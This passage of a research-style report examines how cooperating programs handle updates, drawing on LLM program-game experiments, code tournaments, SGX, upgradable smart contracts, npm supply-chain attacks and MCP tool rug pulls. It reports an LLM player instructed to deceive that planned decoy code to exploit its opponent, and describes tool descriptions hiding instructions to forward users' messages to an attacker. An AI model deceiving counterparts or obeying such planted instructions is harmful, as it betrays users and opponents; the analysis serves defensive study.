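The same logic is weaker once the programs are in use, because every encounter counts. If Ann moves to version 2 alone and Bob follows after five encounters, each loses 10 points. At a gain of 0.2 points per encounter, they need 50 more encounters to make up the loss.

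## What happened when programs were rewritten between rounds?

No published experiment seems to have updated one of two cooperating programs and varied how large or honest the update was. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which players freely rewrote their programs between rounds, and from tournaments in which programs played against code their authors had never seen.

### Ten versions of each program

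Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had the language model Kimi-K2 play both sides. Each player wrote a Python program, the two programs played a match, and the players then rewrote their programs for the next match. There were ten runs of ten matches each.

Before each rewrite, a player saw the results so far and the code its opponent had used in the last match, but not the code the opponent was writing for the next one. During a match, however, each program received its opponent's current code and could examine it before every move. The program could therefore check for changes that the player hadn't seen when writing it.

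The players faced two games. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma, played ten times per match, with the standard payoffs except that a lone defector got 5 instead of 4. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid that always holds one red and one blue coin. Collecting either coin earns a point, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points, so cooperating means leaving the opponent's coins alone.

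Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the players different objectives. Selfish players aimed only to maximise their own score. Cooperative players had the same aim but were not to deceive or harm their opponents, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive players could mislead their opponents, including through how their code looked.

### Authors took over the reading

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tracked how much each program used its opponent's code while running. This use peaked in the first match and then dropped sharply. In the first match, a program's author had no earlier code to study, so only the program itself could read the opponent's code. From the second match on, the author could study the opponent's last version and build a response into the new program.

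Most of the rewrites responded to the opponent's previous program. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each new program with that one and judged only 9.9% to be independent of it. It classed the rest as copying the opponent's program, defending against it, or trying to exploit or mislead it. This measures how often one model thought players had reacted, not whether their reactions were good.

A deceptive player in the Coin Game shows the risk of responding to an old version. Before the ninth match, it noticed that its opponent's last program chose every move by a fixed rule. It rebuilt that rule inside its own program to predict the opponent's next move and pick the best reply. The new program never examined the opponent's current code, so its predictions depended on the opponent keeping the same rule. The player also planned to disguise the program with a decoy function and misleading comments,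 but the finished version contains neither. Even a routine update to Ann's program may be enough to spoil such an attack.

Attacks that work against only one version of a program are also a problem in later benchmarks. In *RevengeBench* (2026), a language model revises its program over several rounds against an opponent that never changes, sometimes with access to the opponent's source code. The prompt discourages exploits that would fail after a minor change to that code. In *CodeClash* (2025), both players revise their code between rounds, but by default neither can see the other's.

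In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study also grew simpler from match to match. The players settled on variants of tit for tat, which doesn't need access to the opponent's code. Under the study's payoffs, two such programs earn 30 points each over ten games. If Bob's next version always defects, it earns only 14, with 5 points in the first game and 1 in each of the other nine. He therefore has no reason to release it.

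But the players knew that each match had ten games. If Bob's program cooperated in the first nine and defected in the last, Bob would earn 32 points and Ann 27. Ann's program could prevent this only by reading Bob's code. In a one-shot game, her program has no past moves to go on, so reading the code is its only protection. The fall in code reading is therefore weak evidence about one-shot games.

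### Who gained from the rewriting?

Cooperative, selfish and deceptive players all generally earned the most against cooperative ones. Selfish and deceptive players exploited cooperative players only moderately, and deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents. Selfish players were the strongest in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then fed the average payoffs into replicator dynamics, the model of evolution that Duclaux and colleagues also used. In the Coin Game, selfish players took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative players and of deceptive players were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. The researchers suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write, whereas sharing a grid fairly takes more complicated code.

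In this model, the competition was between the players' objectives, which stayed the same while their programs changed. If Bob's objective is known and lasting, Ann may be able to predict his next version better from that objective than from his last version. The experiment can't settle this, because no player changed its objective partway through a run.

### Programs written separately

In a further test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, for programs that cooperate with programs similar to themselves. The model wrote the two programs in each pair independently, so neither could search for an agreed text. The programs could compare code only with simple tools such as keyword searches. Ten pairs played 20 games each and cooperated in 85.5% of their moves.

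The pattern of defections suggests that tit for tat may explain the apparent success of tolerant matching. The programs made 400 moves, of which 58 were defections. Only one of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation was a defection. The other 57 defections came in the first game or after someone had already defected. Tit for tat produces much the same pattern, and the prompt had recommended it as a fallback when the comparison of code was inconclusive.

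The prompt also suggested that a program of fewer than five lines might be safe to cooperate with, but an unconditional defector needs only two. The test included no such program, and neither side updated its code, so it doesn't show whether these programs would have noticed a hostile version.

### Can a language model recognise a renamed program?

If Ann's program asks a language model to judge Bob's new version, the model must not be misled by superficial changes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this with SPARC, a benchmark of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model reads a program and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten games against an unconditional cooperator. The experimenters tested each program in its original form, then without comments and with uninformative class names, and finally with nearly every name scrambled. The table gives the share of correct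 predictions for six of the twelve models, all of which reasoned step by step:

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | Nearly all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

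Renaming did little harm to the better models. For updates, it matters more whether a program gets the same verdict before and after the change, which the accuracy scores don't measure. With o4-mini, 12.4% of the verdicts were wrong on the original code and 15.8% on the scrambled code. The share of verdicts that changed could therefore be anywhere from about 3%, if the errors overlapped as much as possible, to about 28%, if they didn't overlap at all.

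The task was also easier than judging an update from someone who may be hostile, because no program was written to fool the reader and the models had probably seen many of the strategies in training. A program could also cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, which is what the benchmark tests, and still defect against Ann.

All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier. Glass (2026) used newer models for a related task in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. One player, the dictator, can either share a sum of money equally with a recipient or take all of it. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain English, and a language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Pairing each of the nine strategies as dictator with all nine as recipient, including its own copy, gives 81 decisions.

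Glass first used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, then repeated all 81 decisions with two other models. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the first judge on 79 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 matched it on 78. The disagreements were all about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counts as reciprocal.

Replacing the judge is also a kind of update. Suppose Ann's program relies on a language model to read Bob's, and she upgrades the model. At the rate Glass found, two or three verdicts in 81 would change even though nobody edited either strategy. An upgrade can also introduce refusals. Claude Fable 5's security filter blocked eight decisions involving one harmless strategy, and Glass had to use an older model for those. Ann's program would need a fallback too, or it might treat a refusal as a reason to defect.

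A strategy called Mirror shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. When Mirror meets its copy, this rule is consistent with both sharing and with both taking everything. All three judges chose sharing, but Glass points out that nothing in the strategy requires it. Unlike cooperation between two FairBots, which follows from a theorem, cooperation between two Mirrors depends on the judge's choice, and a future model might choose differently.

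### How small updates wear cooperation away

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) studied long series of tiny updates, rather than the complete rewrites that language models often make. Two learning agents played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with ten times the standard payoffs, adjusted their strategies slightly, and played again. Each agent could work out exactly how the other's current strategy would respond to its own.

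A strategy consisted of four probabilities: the chance of predicting the opponent's action before choosing, and the chances of cooperating without a prediction, after predicting cooperation, and after predicting defection. One such strategy, ε-grounded FairBot, almost always predicts the opponent's action and copies the prediction. When it doesn't predict, it cooperates.

Hutter started pairs of agents close to ε-grounded FairBot, so at first they cooperated most of the time. Some agents changed their strategy in whatever direction would raise their payoff if the opponent stayed the same. Cooperation between these agents began to decay after a few hundred updates, although every update had seemed like an improvement.

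Cooperation began to decay when agents became too willing to cooperate. An agent that is only close to ε-grounded FairBot occasionally defects by accident, and if both agents copy the defections they predict, one accident can lead to more. An agent therefore does better by cooperating without predicting its opponent's move. But checking less often also reduces what its opponent loses by defecting.

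Each step towards unconditional cooperation is a faithful update, but it weakens the condition that gave the opponent a reason to cooperate. So besides testing her updates for compatibility, Ann has to check that each new version still defects against defectors, even if none of its current counterparts defects.

Cooperation could become vulnerable in a similar way in the evolutionary experiments of Duclaux and colleagues. In most of their populations, FairBot ended up alongside unconditional cooperators, which earn just as much as FairBot while everyone cooperates. But defectors could invade a population made up entirely of unconditional cooperators.

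Hutter's other agents accounted for how their opponent would update in response to them. Starting from the same point, they kept cooperating for all 1,000 updates. They also learned to cooperate from random starting points, with average payoffs of about 29 out of a possible 30. Only the agents that ignored each other's learning failed to reach cooperation, though Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite Hutter's work as showing that transparent learning agents don't reach it.

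Foresight did not help in every game. In chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, an agent could use foresight to force its opponent to back down. When both agents tried this, they could end up with their worst outcome.

### Rewriting in turn

Updates can disrupt coordination even when nobody wants to exploit anyone. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used games in which both players wanted the same outcome. They had o4-mini rewrite the two players' programs alternately, each time looking for the best response to the other program's current code. The finished programs didn't read each other, so a program could respond to a change in the other only by being rewritten.

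In three simple games, the players reached the best joint outcome immediately or after one rewrite. They had more trouble with a foraging game, in which both had to stand next to a piece of food and pick it up together. Results there varied widely between rewrites and got worse in the later stages, and some versions didn't run.

Lin and colleagues dealt with this by keeping every pair of versions and returning the best pair, which came from the 16th step. Ann and Bob could do the same if they kept their old versions, but they would both have to go back to the same pair, because the recorded result is for those two programs together. An old program may do badly with the other player's latest one.

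### Tournaments between strangers

In 2013, members of the web forum LessWrong submitted 21 programs to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three ignored the code and chose their moves at random. Glass takes this as a sign that attempts to analyze the code had failed badly.

Luck played a large part, though. Each pair of programs met only once, and three entries that always cooperated finished with 24, 26 and 28 points. When a participant ran the tournament another 100 times, the official winner came third on average. The two programs ahead of it defected against almost everyone. One of them waited nine seconds before defecting, to make opponents that ran it repeatedly exceed the time limit.

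The program that finished last looked for particular words in its opponent's code. It cooperated with one of the habitual defectors because that program contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with a program that did nothing but defect, because it treated the absence of "quine", "eval" and "thread" as a good sign. Oesterheld recalls a tournament winner that contained the right words. The defector containing "quine" fits that description only loosely, since it officially tied for fourth place and came second in the reruns.

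Another entrant had given a program a token so that it could recognise itself. After the tournament, the entrant published the token and invited anyone who later played against the same programs to include it.

Running an opponent's code also caused problems. One program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used a common instruction in its usual form, because the program's author had replaced that instruction with a version that required an extra input. Glass reports that the programming language for a second tournament, in 2014, included a protected way to simulate opponents.

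Neither tournament tested how programs cope with updates. A tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold comes closer, because its organiser publishes every program after each round. According to *Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a match lasts for a random number of games between 1 and 100. Entrants therefore can't plan to defect in a known last game, but they can study the previous round's code before writing their next program, as Kimi-K2 did. A secret marker would be safe for only one round, because every entrant could copy it after that.

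## What has happened where deployed software trusts code that changes?

Much of the software in use today relies on code that someone else can change. It differs from a program game in two main ways: a customer has to trust a supplier's code but the supplier rarely has to trust the customer's, and few of these systems test what new code will do. But their designers faced Ann's choice between rejecting harmless updates and letting in hostile ones, and researchers have counted the results in some cases.

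### Measuring the code or trusting its signer

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in an enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects from other software on the machine. Suppose Ann wants to send confidential data to Bob's enclave, but only if it runs the right code. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes two identities that the processor records for each enclave. One, called the measurement, is a hash of the enclave's code and data, their positions in memory and their security settings. The other is a hash of the public key of whoever signed the enclave, usually its developer. Ann receives both in a signed report and decides which to check.

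Checking the measurement works like a list of approved hashes. Adding a comment may not change the hash, because compilers discard comments, but almost any bug fix will, and Bob's enclave then gets nothing until Ann approves the new hash. Checking the signer works like a version range in which only Bob can issue the version numbers. It accepts all his repairs without Ann doing anything, but it would also accept a hostile version that he signed.

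Developers face the same choice about later versions of their own enclave. An enclave loses its data when it shuts down unless it first seals the data, or encrypts it with a key that the processor derives from one of the two identities. Intel (2016) warns developers that a new build can't open the old data if the key comes from the measurement, whereas a key derived from the signer lets later versions open it. Intel's simplified sealing function uses the signer by default, so a developer who doesn't consider the choice trusts every later version.

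Trusting the signer would also let an old version with a known flaw read new data. To prevent this, each enclave carries a security version number, and the processor gives it keys only for its own number and lower ones. If Bob fixes a flaw and raises the number from 3 to 4, the new version can read what the old one stored, but the old one can't read what the new one stores. An attacker who reinstalls the flawed version gets only the old data. The scheme doesn't protect an old version from a hostile successor, which would have a higher number and could therefore read the old version's data.

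Two enclaves on the same machine can also check each other, which brings SGX closer to a program game. If each had to contain the other's measurement in its own code, neither measurement could be computed first, because each is a hash of the code that contains the other. Checking signers avoids this problem because a developer's key doesn't depend on the code. The attestation report shows which code is running or who signed it, but Ann still has to find out whether that code will cooperate.

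### Contracts with replaceable code

Writers on program games often give smart contracts as a real example of code that commits its owner. These are programs stored on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, and they can hold and pay out money. On Ethereum, the largest blockchain of this kind, developers normally can't change a contract's code after they deploy it. They also can't repair it, so they have found ways around the restriction. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications*, describe six, of which the most popular is the proxy:

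1. Users deal with a proxy contract, whose address and code never change.
2. The proxy stores the users' balances and the address of a second contract, the logic contract.
3. When a user sends an instruction, the proxy runs the logic contract's code on its own stored data.
4. To upgrade, the owner deploys a new logic contract and writes its address into the proxy.

The proxy's code is the same before and after an upgrade, although its behaviour may have changed completely. Text matching likewise misses changes to a routine that a program calls from a separate file. To know what they have agreed to, users have to follow the stored address, read the code there and find out who can replace it.

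Estimates of how common proxies are vary widely. Ebrahimi and Adams (2025), in *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum*, classified 14.2% of the 50 million contracts that existed in September 2022 as proxies. *Proxion* (2024) associates half of all Ethereum contracts with the pattern. Neither figure measures how much code has changed, since some proxies always point to the same logic contract and many others could switch but never do. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, looked for changes on Ethereum and the BSC blockchain. They found 830,387 contracts that could be upgraded this way and 83,085 that had been.

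Users often couldn't have noticed the upgrades, because the main websites for inspecting contracts failed to recognise 64,273 of the upgraded contracts and, in another 319 cases, displayed code that the contract didn't run. One such contract stored the address of its real code somewhere other than the place these websites check, where it kept a different address.

Wang and colleagues also collected 37 security incidents connected with upgrades, involving more than $400 million. Someone installed malicious code in 14 of them, with losses of about $115 million. Most of these attackers had stolen the private keys that controlled upgrades, so the malicious updates did not come from the developers users had decided to trust. But Wang and colleagues class the loss of about $32 million at Meerkat Finance in 2021 as a rug pull, in which a project's own operators take the money.

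Most of the other 23 incidents look like mistakes. A 2024 upgrade of the Ronin Bridge added a variable but left it at zero, which let attackers get past a security check and take about $12 million. A 2023 upgrade of AAVE, a lending service, removed a function that other contracts still called. This froze about $110 million for a week, though nobody stole anything. It is the study's clearest case of damage from lost compatibility, and the frozen sum was nearly as large as the total stolen through malicious upgrades. Wang and colleagues advise developers to keep old functions when they add new ones, which is the "accept" step of a staged transition without the "drop" step.

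### Time to leave

Some contracts give users notice of a change so that they can withdraw their money before it takes effect. This matters most for rollups, services that process transactions outside Ethereum and record the results on it. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) models a process in which the operator announces an upgrade and a countdown starts. During the countdown, users can force their transactions through, even those that the new version would block.

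L2BEAT, a website that rates rollups, requires at least seven days' notice of code changes for its "Stage 1" rating, except for changes by a project's Security Council, a group with emergency powers. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) recommends at least 30 days for any change that isn't an emergency. According to IPTF, which cites that analysis in a guide on Ethereum's website, 86% of 129 projects allowed instant upgrades, which gave users no time to leave. Notice also has to be longer than a withdrawal takes. If withdrawing money takes seven days, seven days' notice leaves users no time to read the new code first.

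A delay is useless if an upgrade can remove it. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes an attack on UPCX, a payment project whose contract delayed withdrawals by seven days. The attacker gained control of upgrades, rewrote the withdrawal function to skip the delay, and took 18.4 million tokens in one transaction. The contract had nothing like part (b) of Bob's update rule, which requires every successor to keep the rule.

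Under the standard payoffs, a user who leaves in time gets something like the 1 from mutual defection, instead of the 0 from staying with a hostile version. Nothing in the arrangement tests the new code, so users still depend on someone reading it during the notice period. The arrangement also has no counterpart to Ann's own updates, because the contract's behavior doesn't depend on what software its users run.

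### Pinning a package or accepting a range

Most programs include packages, which are components that other people maintain. JavaScript developers get them from a registry called npm. A developer can pin a package to one exact version, as a list of approved texts would, or accept a range of versions, which is npm's default. Accepting a range means trusting every account that can publish new versions of the package.

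On March 31, 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of axios, one of the most widely used npm packages. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that these versions installed software that gave the attacker remote control of the victim's machine. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software, were available for only four or five hours, but *Dependency cooldowns* reports that thousands of developers had passwords and keys stolen.

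*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) tested pinning as a defence by simulating how the dependencies of real JavaScript projects would have developed over twelve months with and without pins, assuming that nobody updated a pin during that time. Pinning all direct dependencies raised the average number of outdated ones by nearly half, from 5.96 to 8.78, and exposure to known security flaws by about a quarter.

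In return, projects gained almost no protection, as the average number of packages that could still change by themselves fell only from 432 to 428. A pin fixes the package a developer chose, but not the packages it depends on, most of which still accept version ranges. The researchers estimate that pinning even increases the number of changeable packages in projects with more than 498 dependencies, which make up 26% of the GitHub projects in the study. Pins make it harder for several packages to share one copy of a dependency, so npm installs more copies, and each can bring in changeable packages of its own.

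CliqueBot doesn't have this problem, because its whole program is in the text it compares. The nearest equivalent for packages is a lock file, which records the exact version of everything a project uses. But a lock file protects only the application it belongs to, and a package's lock file doesn't carry over to the projects that include the package.

He and colleagues then simulated a joint effort in which the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies and checked every update before accepting it. A malicious update spread to nearly 30% fewer downloads on average, and the reduction could reach 75% if npm also let the maintainers pass on a complete set of pins. Both figures assume that the maintainers react immediately and catch every attack, but the results still suggest that a few careful reviewers at well-chosen packages could do more than everyone pinning separately.

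### Which checks would have stopped the attacks?

In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The attacks involved 41 releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Santos-Grueiro also tested several rules that a cautious user might apply to each new release.

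One rule for accepting an update requires the same digital signer as before. Under another, which is optional, the package manager pnpm refuses a release if the evidence of how it was published is weaker than it was for an earlier release. This evidence can include the signed record left when a project publishes through an automated build system. The simplest rule is to wait before installing a new release.

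| Rule | Malicious releases stopped, of 41 | Cost to harmless updates |
|---|---|---|
| Same signer, compared in full | 0 | Alerts on 75.8% of packages with two or more signed releases |
| No weaker evidence than before | 17 | Blocks installation of 1.6% of popular and 7.6% of recently updated packages |
| Wait one day | 36 | Delays every update by a day |
| Wait seven days | 40 | Delays every update by a week |

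The signer rule raises many false alarms and stops no attacks. The false alarms occur largely because a signer's full name includes a label for the code's branch or release, which often changes between versions. Ignoring the label cuts the alert rate from 75.8% to 13.9%, much as ignoring comments helps CliqueBot. The rule misses the attacks because it skips unsigned releases, and all the malicious ones were unsigned. Comparing the publisher's account doesn't help either, because the attackers used accounts that the packages already trusted.

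The evidence rule does better, but it blocks good updates too. Of the 16 popular packages it refused to install, 14 failed because of a single release, semver 6.3.1, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older series of versions. If pnpm compared releases only within the same series, it would accept this fix, but also one of the two malicious versions of axios, which the attacker had added to an older series. The registry's records for that version matched those for the maintainers' release just before it, except for an email address on the account. The rule stopped 17 of the attackers' releases, but Santos-Grueiro estimates that they could have got 15 of those through by adding evidence.

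Waiting works so well because other people usually find the problem first. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a similar count by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. Tassio (2026) studied how long it took to detect malicious npm packages and recommends waiting eight days.

Some malicious packages stay available much longer. An earlier study cited by He and colleagues found an average of 209 days between publication and removal. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a few very long cases can raise an average but not a median, and Santos-Grueiro studied attacks documented well enough to reconstruct. Still, a week's wait may offer less protection for obscure packages than these results suggest.

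The figures also come from a period when few projects waited before updating. Tanaka and colleagues found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects set a waiting period in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, between July 2025 and April 2026. Most of those 135 chose seven days. Willison (2026) reports that GitHub made a waiting period the default in July 2026.

*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that nobody knows how long attacks would go unnoticed if everyone waited. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* adds that those who wait leave others to take the risk. The objection is strongest for attacks that are discovered only when they hurt someone. Security companies also scan new releases, and can detect some attacks before anyone is hurt. The second article proposes that the registry hold back every release for a few days. Maintainers would then be notified of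 releases in their name and could stop any they hadn't made. LWN points out that this would make stolen credentials less valuable.

Waiting resembles a notice period in which Ann accepts an update unless somebody objects. It doesn't reduce compatibility, but it delays every update, including urgent repairs unless she makes exceptions for them. Since nobody tests the update against her particular program, an attacker could target only her or keep the malicious code inactive until the wait was over. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* notes that ordinary security flaws, which nobody planted, also get through any waiting period because they may stay hidden for years.

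### Agent tools that change after approval

AI agents often use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that appeared in late 2024. A provider runs the tool on a server and describes it in ordinary language. The agent's language model uses that description to determine when and how to use the tool. After a user approves a tool, such as one that looks up the weather, the provider can change its description, its code or both.

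Security researchers call this a rug pull too, and *MCPXKIT* (2025) credits the firm Invariant Labs with describing it first. According to *ETDI* (2025), it works because the agent's software typically remembers an approved tool by its name and doesn't recheck its full definition before each use. If the name stays the same, the user isn't asked to approve the tool again. *MCPGuard* (2025) adds that MCP implementations have no compulsory system for signing versions or recording changes. According to *MCP-38* (2026), they also don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

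This is the Heron case, a hostile update under an unchanged name. Trusting the name preserves compatibility, because every update is accepted, but it offers no protection once the provider turns hostile or loses control of the server.

Comparing the description's hash with that of the approved version would catch some of these changes, but it would also require a new approval for every corrected spelling mistake, as CliqueBot does. It would also miss a variant that *MCP-38* lists, in which the provider puts malicious code behind an unchanged description. When the code runs on the provider's server, the agent can't read it, so it can't use text matching or proof. It can only try the tool on sample requests, which fails if the tool can detect that it is being tested.

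Another variant uses many small changes, none of which looks alarming by itself. A rule that compares each version only with the last one could accept them all. In Santos-Grueiro's replay of package attacks, the evidence rule stopped 17 malicious releases when it compared each release with the package's whole history, but only 5 when it compared each release with just the previous one. After the first malicious release, the next one no longer looked any worse than its predecessor.

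Published work explains how such attacks on agents operate, but nobody seems to have counted how often they have happened or measured the losses. The best-documented losses in AI software come from ordinary packages. On March 24, 2026, Willison reported an attack on LiteLLM, a package that programs use to call language models. Santos-Grueiro's study includes this attack, and the evidence rule would have stopped none of the malicious releases, because LiteLLM's earlier releases carried no evidence to compare them with.

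Agent tools also pose a danger that program games leave out. Ann's program can read Bob's code without being changed by it, whereas a language model may follow instructions in a tool's description. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that attackers can use invisible characters to hide such instructions from human reviewers. *MCPGuard* gives the example of a description with an instruction to forward all the user's messages to the attacker. A changed description can therefore do harm even if the agent never uses the tool, so it is safest to compare it with the approved version before the model reads it.

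## What does each approach cost when an update may be hostile?

Santos-Grueiro judged each rule for package updates by how many attacks it stopped and how many harmless updates it blocked. The same two numbers are enough to compare the tests that Ann's program might apply to Bob's. This comparison is an illustration based on the standard payoffs and doesn't come from a published study.

### Four tests and one formula

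Let *q* now stand for the chance that Bob's update is faithful. Otherwise it is hostile and always defects against Ann. Her test wrongly rejects a share *f* of faithful updates and catches a share *m* of hostile ones. If a rejected counterpart defects in return, Ann gets 3 from a faithful update she accepts, 1 from any update she rejects, and 0 from a hostile update she accepts. Her average per encounter is

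*q*(3 − 2*f*) + (1 − *q*)*m*

Exact matching rejects every update, so *f* and *m* are both 1. Accepting every version in a range makes both 0. A sound proof test rejects every hostile update but accepts only a share *r* of the faithful ones. The value of *r* depends on Ann's proof budget and how Bob writes his code. ε-grounded FairBot accepts every faithful update and defects against a hostile one with probability 1 − ε. The table uses assumed values of 0.8 for *r* and 0.01 for ε.

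| Approach | *f* | *m* | Ann's average | *q* = 0.95 | *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accepting a range | 0 | 0 | 3*q* | 2.85 | 0.60 |
| Sound proof test | 1 − *r* | 1 | 1 + 2*qr* | 2.52 | 1.32 |
| ε-grounded simulation | 0 | 1 − ε | 3*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − ε) | 2.90 | 1.39 |

Accepting a range beats exact matching when *q* is above 1/3, and it beats the proof test when *q* is above 1/(3 − 2*r*), or about 71% here. So if most updates are faithful, Ann can lose more by rejecting good versions she can't prove anything about than by accepting a few bad ones.

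Simulation has the highest average in both columns, and with these values of *r* and ε it beats proof as long as at least 1 update in 41 is faithful. But this assumes that hostile versions behave the same on Ann's machine as in the game. If half of them can tell the difference and cooperate only while she is running them, her average at *q* = 0.2 drops from 1.39 to just under 1, and she would do as well with exact matching. The proof test doesn't depend on this assumption. The figures exclude the computing time that both methods need.

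### When Bob can read the test

Bob can read Ann's test before he chooses an update, so *q* isn't fixed. A faithful update earns him 3 − 2*f* on average, and a hostile one earns him 4 − 3*m*. If Ann's test is a version range, these averages are 3 and 4, so Bob chooses the hostile update, and both *q* and Ann's average fall to 0. The break-even chance of 1/3 is useful only for defections that Bob doesn't choose, such as those caused by a bug.

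Philosophers found a similar difficulty in David Gauthier's case for constrained maximization, the policy of cooperating with those who would cooperate in return. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) added the possibility of accidental exploitation to Gauthier's model and concluded that the argument arguably works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Treating *q* as fixed makes Bob such a rule-follower.

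Bob prefers the faithful update when 3 − 2*f* is more than 4 − 3*m*, which means that

*m* > (1 + 2*f*)/3

Block and Levine's *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games* (2012) derived a condition of this form for players who receive an unreliable signal of whether they are both following the same code of conduct. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the probability that the signal exposes a deviator must be at least 20% plus four fifths of the false-alarm rate. With the standard payoffs, the same calculation gives the condition above, so a checker that never raises a false alarm must catch at least a third of hostile updates, and one that wrongly rejects 10% of faithful updates must catch at least 40%.

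A checker can therefore make many mistakes and still deter Bob, although each mistake lowers Ann's payoff. For simulation, *f* is 0 and *m* is 1 − ε, so the condition reproduces Oesterheld's upper limit of 2/3 on ε. For a version range, *m* is 0 and the condition fails, which is consistent with the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues on undetectable deviations. With exact matching, both sides of the condition equal 1. Bob earns 1 from either kind of update, so he does best by not updating and continuing to earn 3, which is a problem if his program needs a security fix.

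The proof test gives Bob the best incentives, because he earns 3 from a faithful update that is recognised and only 1 from a hostile one. As he makes his code easier to prove things about, *r* rises towards 1 and Ann's average rises towards 3.

### How long can a hostile update stay hidden?

If a test misses a hostile update, Ann may still notice afterwards that Bob's program defected. Suppose their programs meet repeatedly, and each encounter counts δ times as much to Bob as the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this discount factor can also represent the probability of another encounter, in which case the expected number of encounters is 1/(1 − δ).

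If Bob's program stays faithful, he gets 3 every time, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in all. If he makes a hostile update that goes unnoticed for *d* encounters and ends cooperation for good afterwards, he gets 4 each time until then and 1 each time from then on:

[4(1 − δ^*d*) + δ^*d*]/(1 − δ)

Staying faithful is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ^*d*, or

δ^*d* ≥ 1/3

| Encounters before Ann notices (*d*) | Lowest δ that keeps Bob faithful | Expected number of encounters |
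|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.803 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.896 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 0.964 | 28 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 92 |

Bob gains from a hostile update, roughly, if it can stay hidden for longer than he expects the relationship to last. At δ = 0.9, he stays faithful if Ann would notice within ten encounters, but not if she would need eleven.

Published results agree with this. Kinateder (2009), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, used the same four payoffs and found a threshold of 1/3 when players see each other's actions immediately. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2013), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, studied news that arrives up to *K* periods late. They split the game into *K* + 1 interleaved series, and players in each series respond only to what happened earlier in that series. Each series works like a game without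 delay with discount factor δ^(*K*+1). An update that stays hidden for *d* encounters corresponds to *K* = *d* − 1, which gives the same condition. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers also prove that two sufficiently patient players can cooperate when delays have no upper limit and a small share of the news never arrives.

Ann can do better if Bob can't predict when she will discover a hostile update. When *d* varies, the average of δ^*d* must reach 1/3 to deter Bob, and the chance of catching him early raises that average. Suppose Ann has a 1 in 18 chance of inspecting Bob's program after each encounter. At δ = 0.9, this deters Bob even though a hostile update would survive for 18 encounters on average. A fixed delay of 11 encounters would not deter him.

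An unreliable check at the start also helps. In Block and Levine's one-shot game, the signal had to expose deviators 20% of the time. With two encounters and no false alarms, 10% was enough. By the same reasoning, the standard payoffs and ten encounters require only 1 in 22. Bob's most profitable plan is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last encounter. But if Ann's program detected this plan at the start, it defects every time, and he loses the gains from the nine cooperative rounds too.

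For services built on language models, detecting a change has become cheap. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the test compares averages over repeated requests. It can detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 or more for the two alternatives they tried. The method works only on services that return these probabilities, which 23% of those they could reach through one large gateway did.

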